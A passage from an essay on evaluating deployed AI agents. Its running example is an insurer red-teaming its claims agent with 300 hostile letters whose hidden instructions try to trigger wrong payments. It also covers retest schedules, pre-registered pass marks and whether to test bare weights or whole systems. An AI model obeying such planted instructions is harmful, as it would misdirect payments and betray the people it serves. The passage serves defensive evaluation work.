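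Tse and colleagues tell developers to retest the affected components after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. The insurer's own list should likewise match retests to changes. A new house rule about politeness would require repeating the drafting and refusal tests but not the network test, while giving the agent an email tool would require repeating nearly all the tests. The insurer should also set a date for a retest even if it changes nothing, because attackers will keep improving.

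The insurer should fill in the fields and choose a pass mark before the test starts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about which results would trigger which actions, such as launching or redesigning a system. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering such plans in advance. If the insurer decides beforehand that one wrong payment in 300 hostile letters will stop the launch, a manager can't later dismiss that payment as an unlucky exception.

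### Are there too many combinations to test?

An evaluator could object that a list like this makes testing impossible. If ten of the fields had three options each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible deployments. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts with no success, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Testing every deployment to that standard would take nearly 18 million attempts.

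The insurer can ignore almost all of them because it needs results only for the deployments it might use. A developer that publishes weights has a harder problem because it can't know what people will build with them. It can still test a few bad cases, such as a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing, and report what that copy can do with good tools.

Evaluators can check some of the fields without running the model. The insurer's engineers could replace the model with a short script that requests every action the agent must never take, such as opening a neighbour's file or paying £5,000. If the database and the payment system refuse the script, they will refuse the same requests from any model, whatever prompt or hidden instruction produced them. This test covers thousands of combinations, but only the routes the engineers thought of, and an agent may find a password they had forgotten.

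The objection is harder to answer where the fields affect one another. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, telling a model to check authorisation helped GPT-5.2 far more than DeepSeek V3.2, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted the instruction's effect on one model from its effect on the other. The insurer therefore has to test its weights, prompt and tools together, and spend most of its budget on those tests.

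### Are only tests of the weights comparable?

A second objection is that deployment details make models impossible to compare. If every company tests its own agent with its own prompts, nobody can tell which model is better. A file of weights can be identified by its hash, and any laboratory with enough hardware can repeat the test. On this view, evaluators should test the bare weights and leave deployment to the deployers.

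This is a good argument for testing models under shared conditions, as CAISI does with its harnesses and budgets. But those conditions are themselves a deployment. CAISI had to choose an answer template for mathematics, and that choice changed GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10%. A laboratory that tested weights with the same hash but left out the template would have reported lower scores. The rule would also exclude closed models, which many operators want to compare with open ones.

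Which of two models performs better can depend on the prompt. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 did better than GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use, but much worse when it told the models to check authorisation. A ranking based on either prompt alone would have misled an operator who used the other.

The International Network sensibly suggests that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test. For example, an evaluator may need a different prompt for each model to measure its best performance.

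The insurer can get both kinds of evidence by running the same hostile letters through the plain model in a standard harness and through its own system. Suppose the plain model follows the hidden instructions in 12 of 300 letters, while the insurer's agent never prepares a wrong payment. The first result lets the insurer compare GLM-5.2 with other models tested in that harness. The gap between the two results suggests that the form, the permissions and the checks on tool calls provide much of the protection, so the insurer should keep them when it moves to a newer model.
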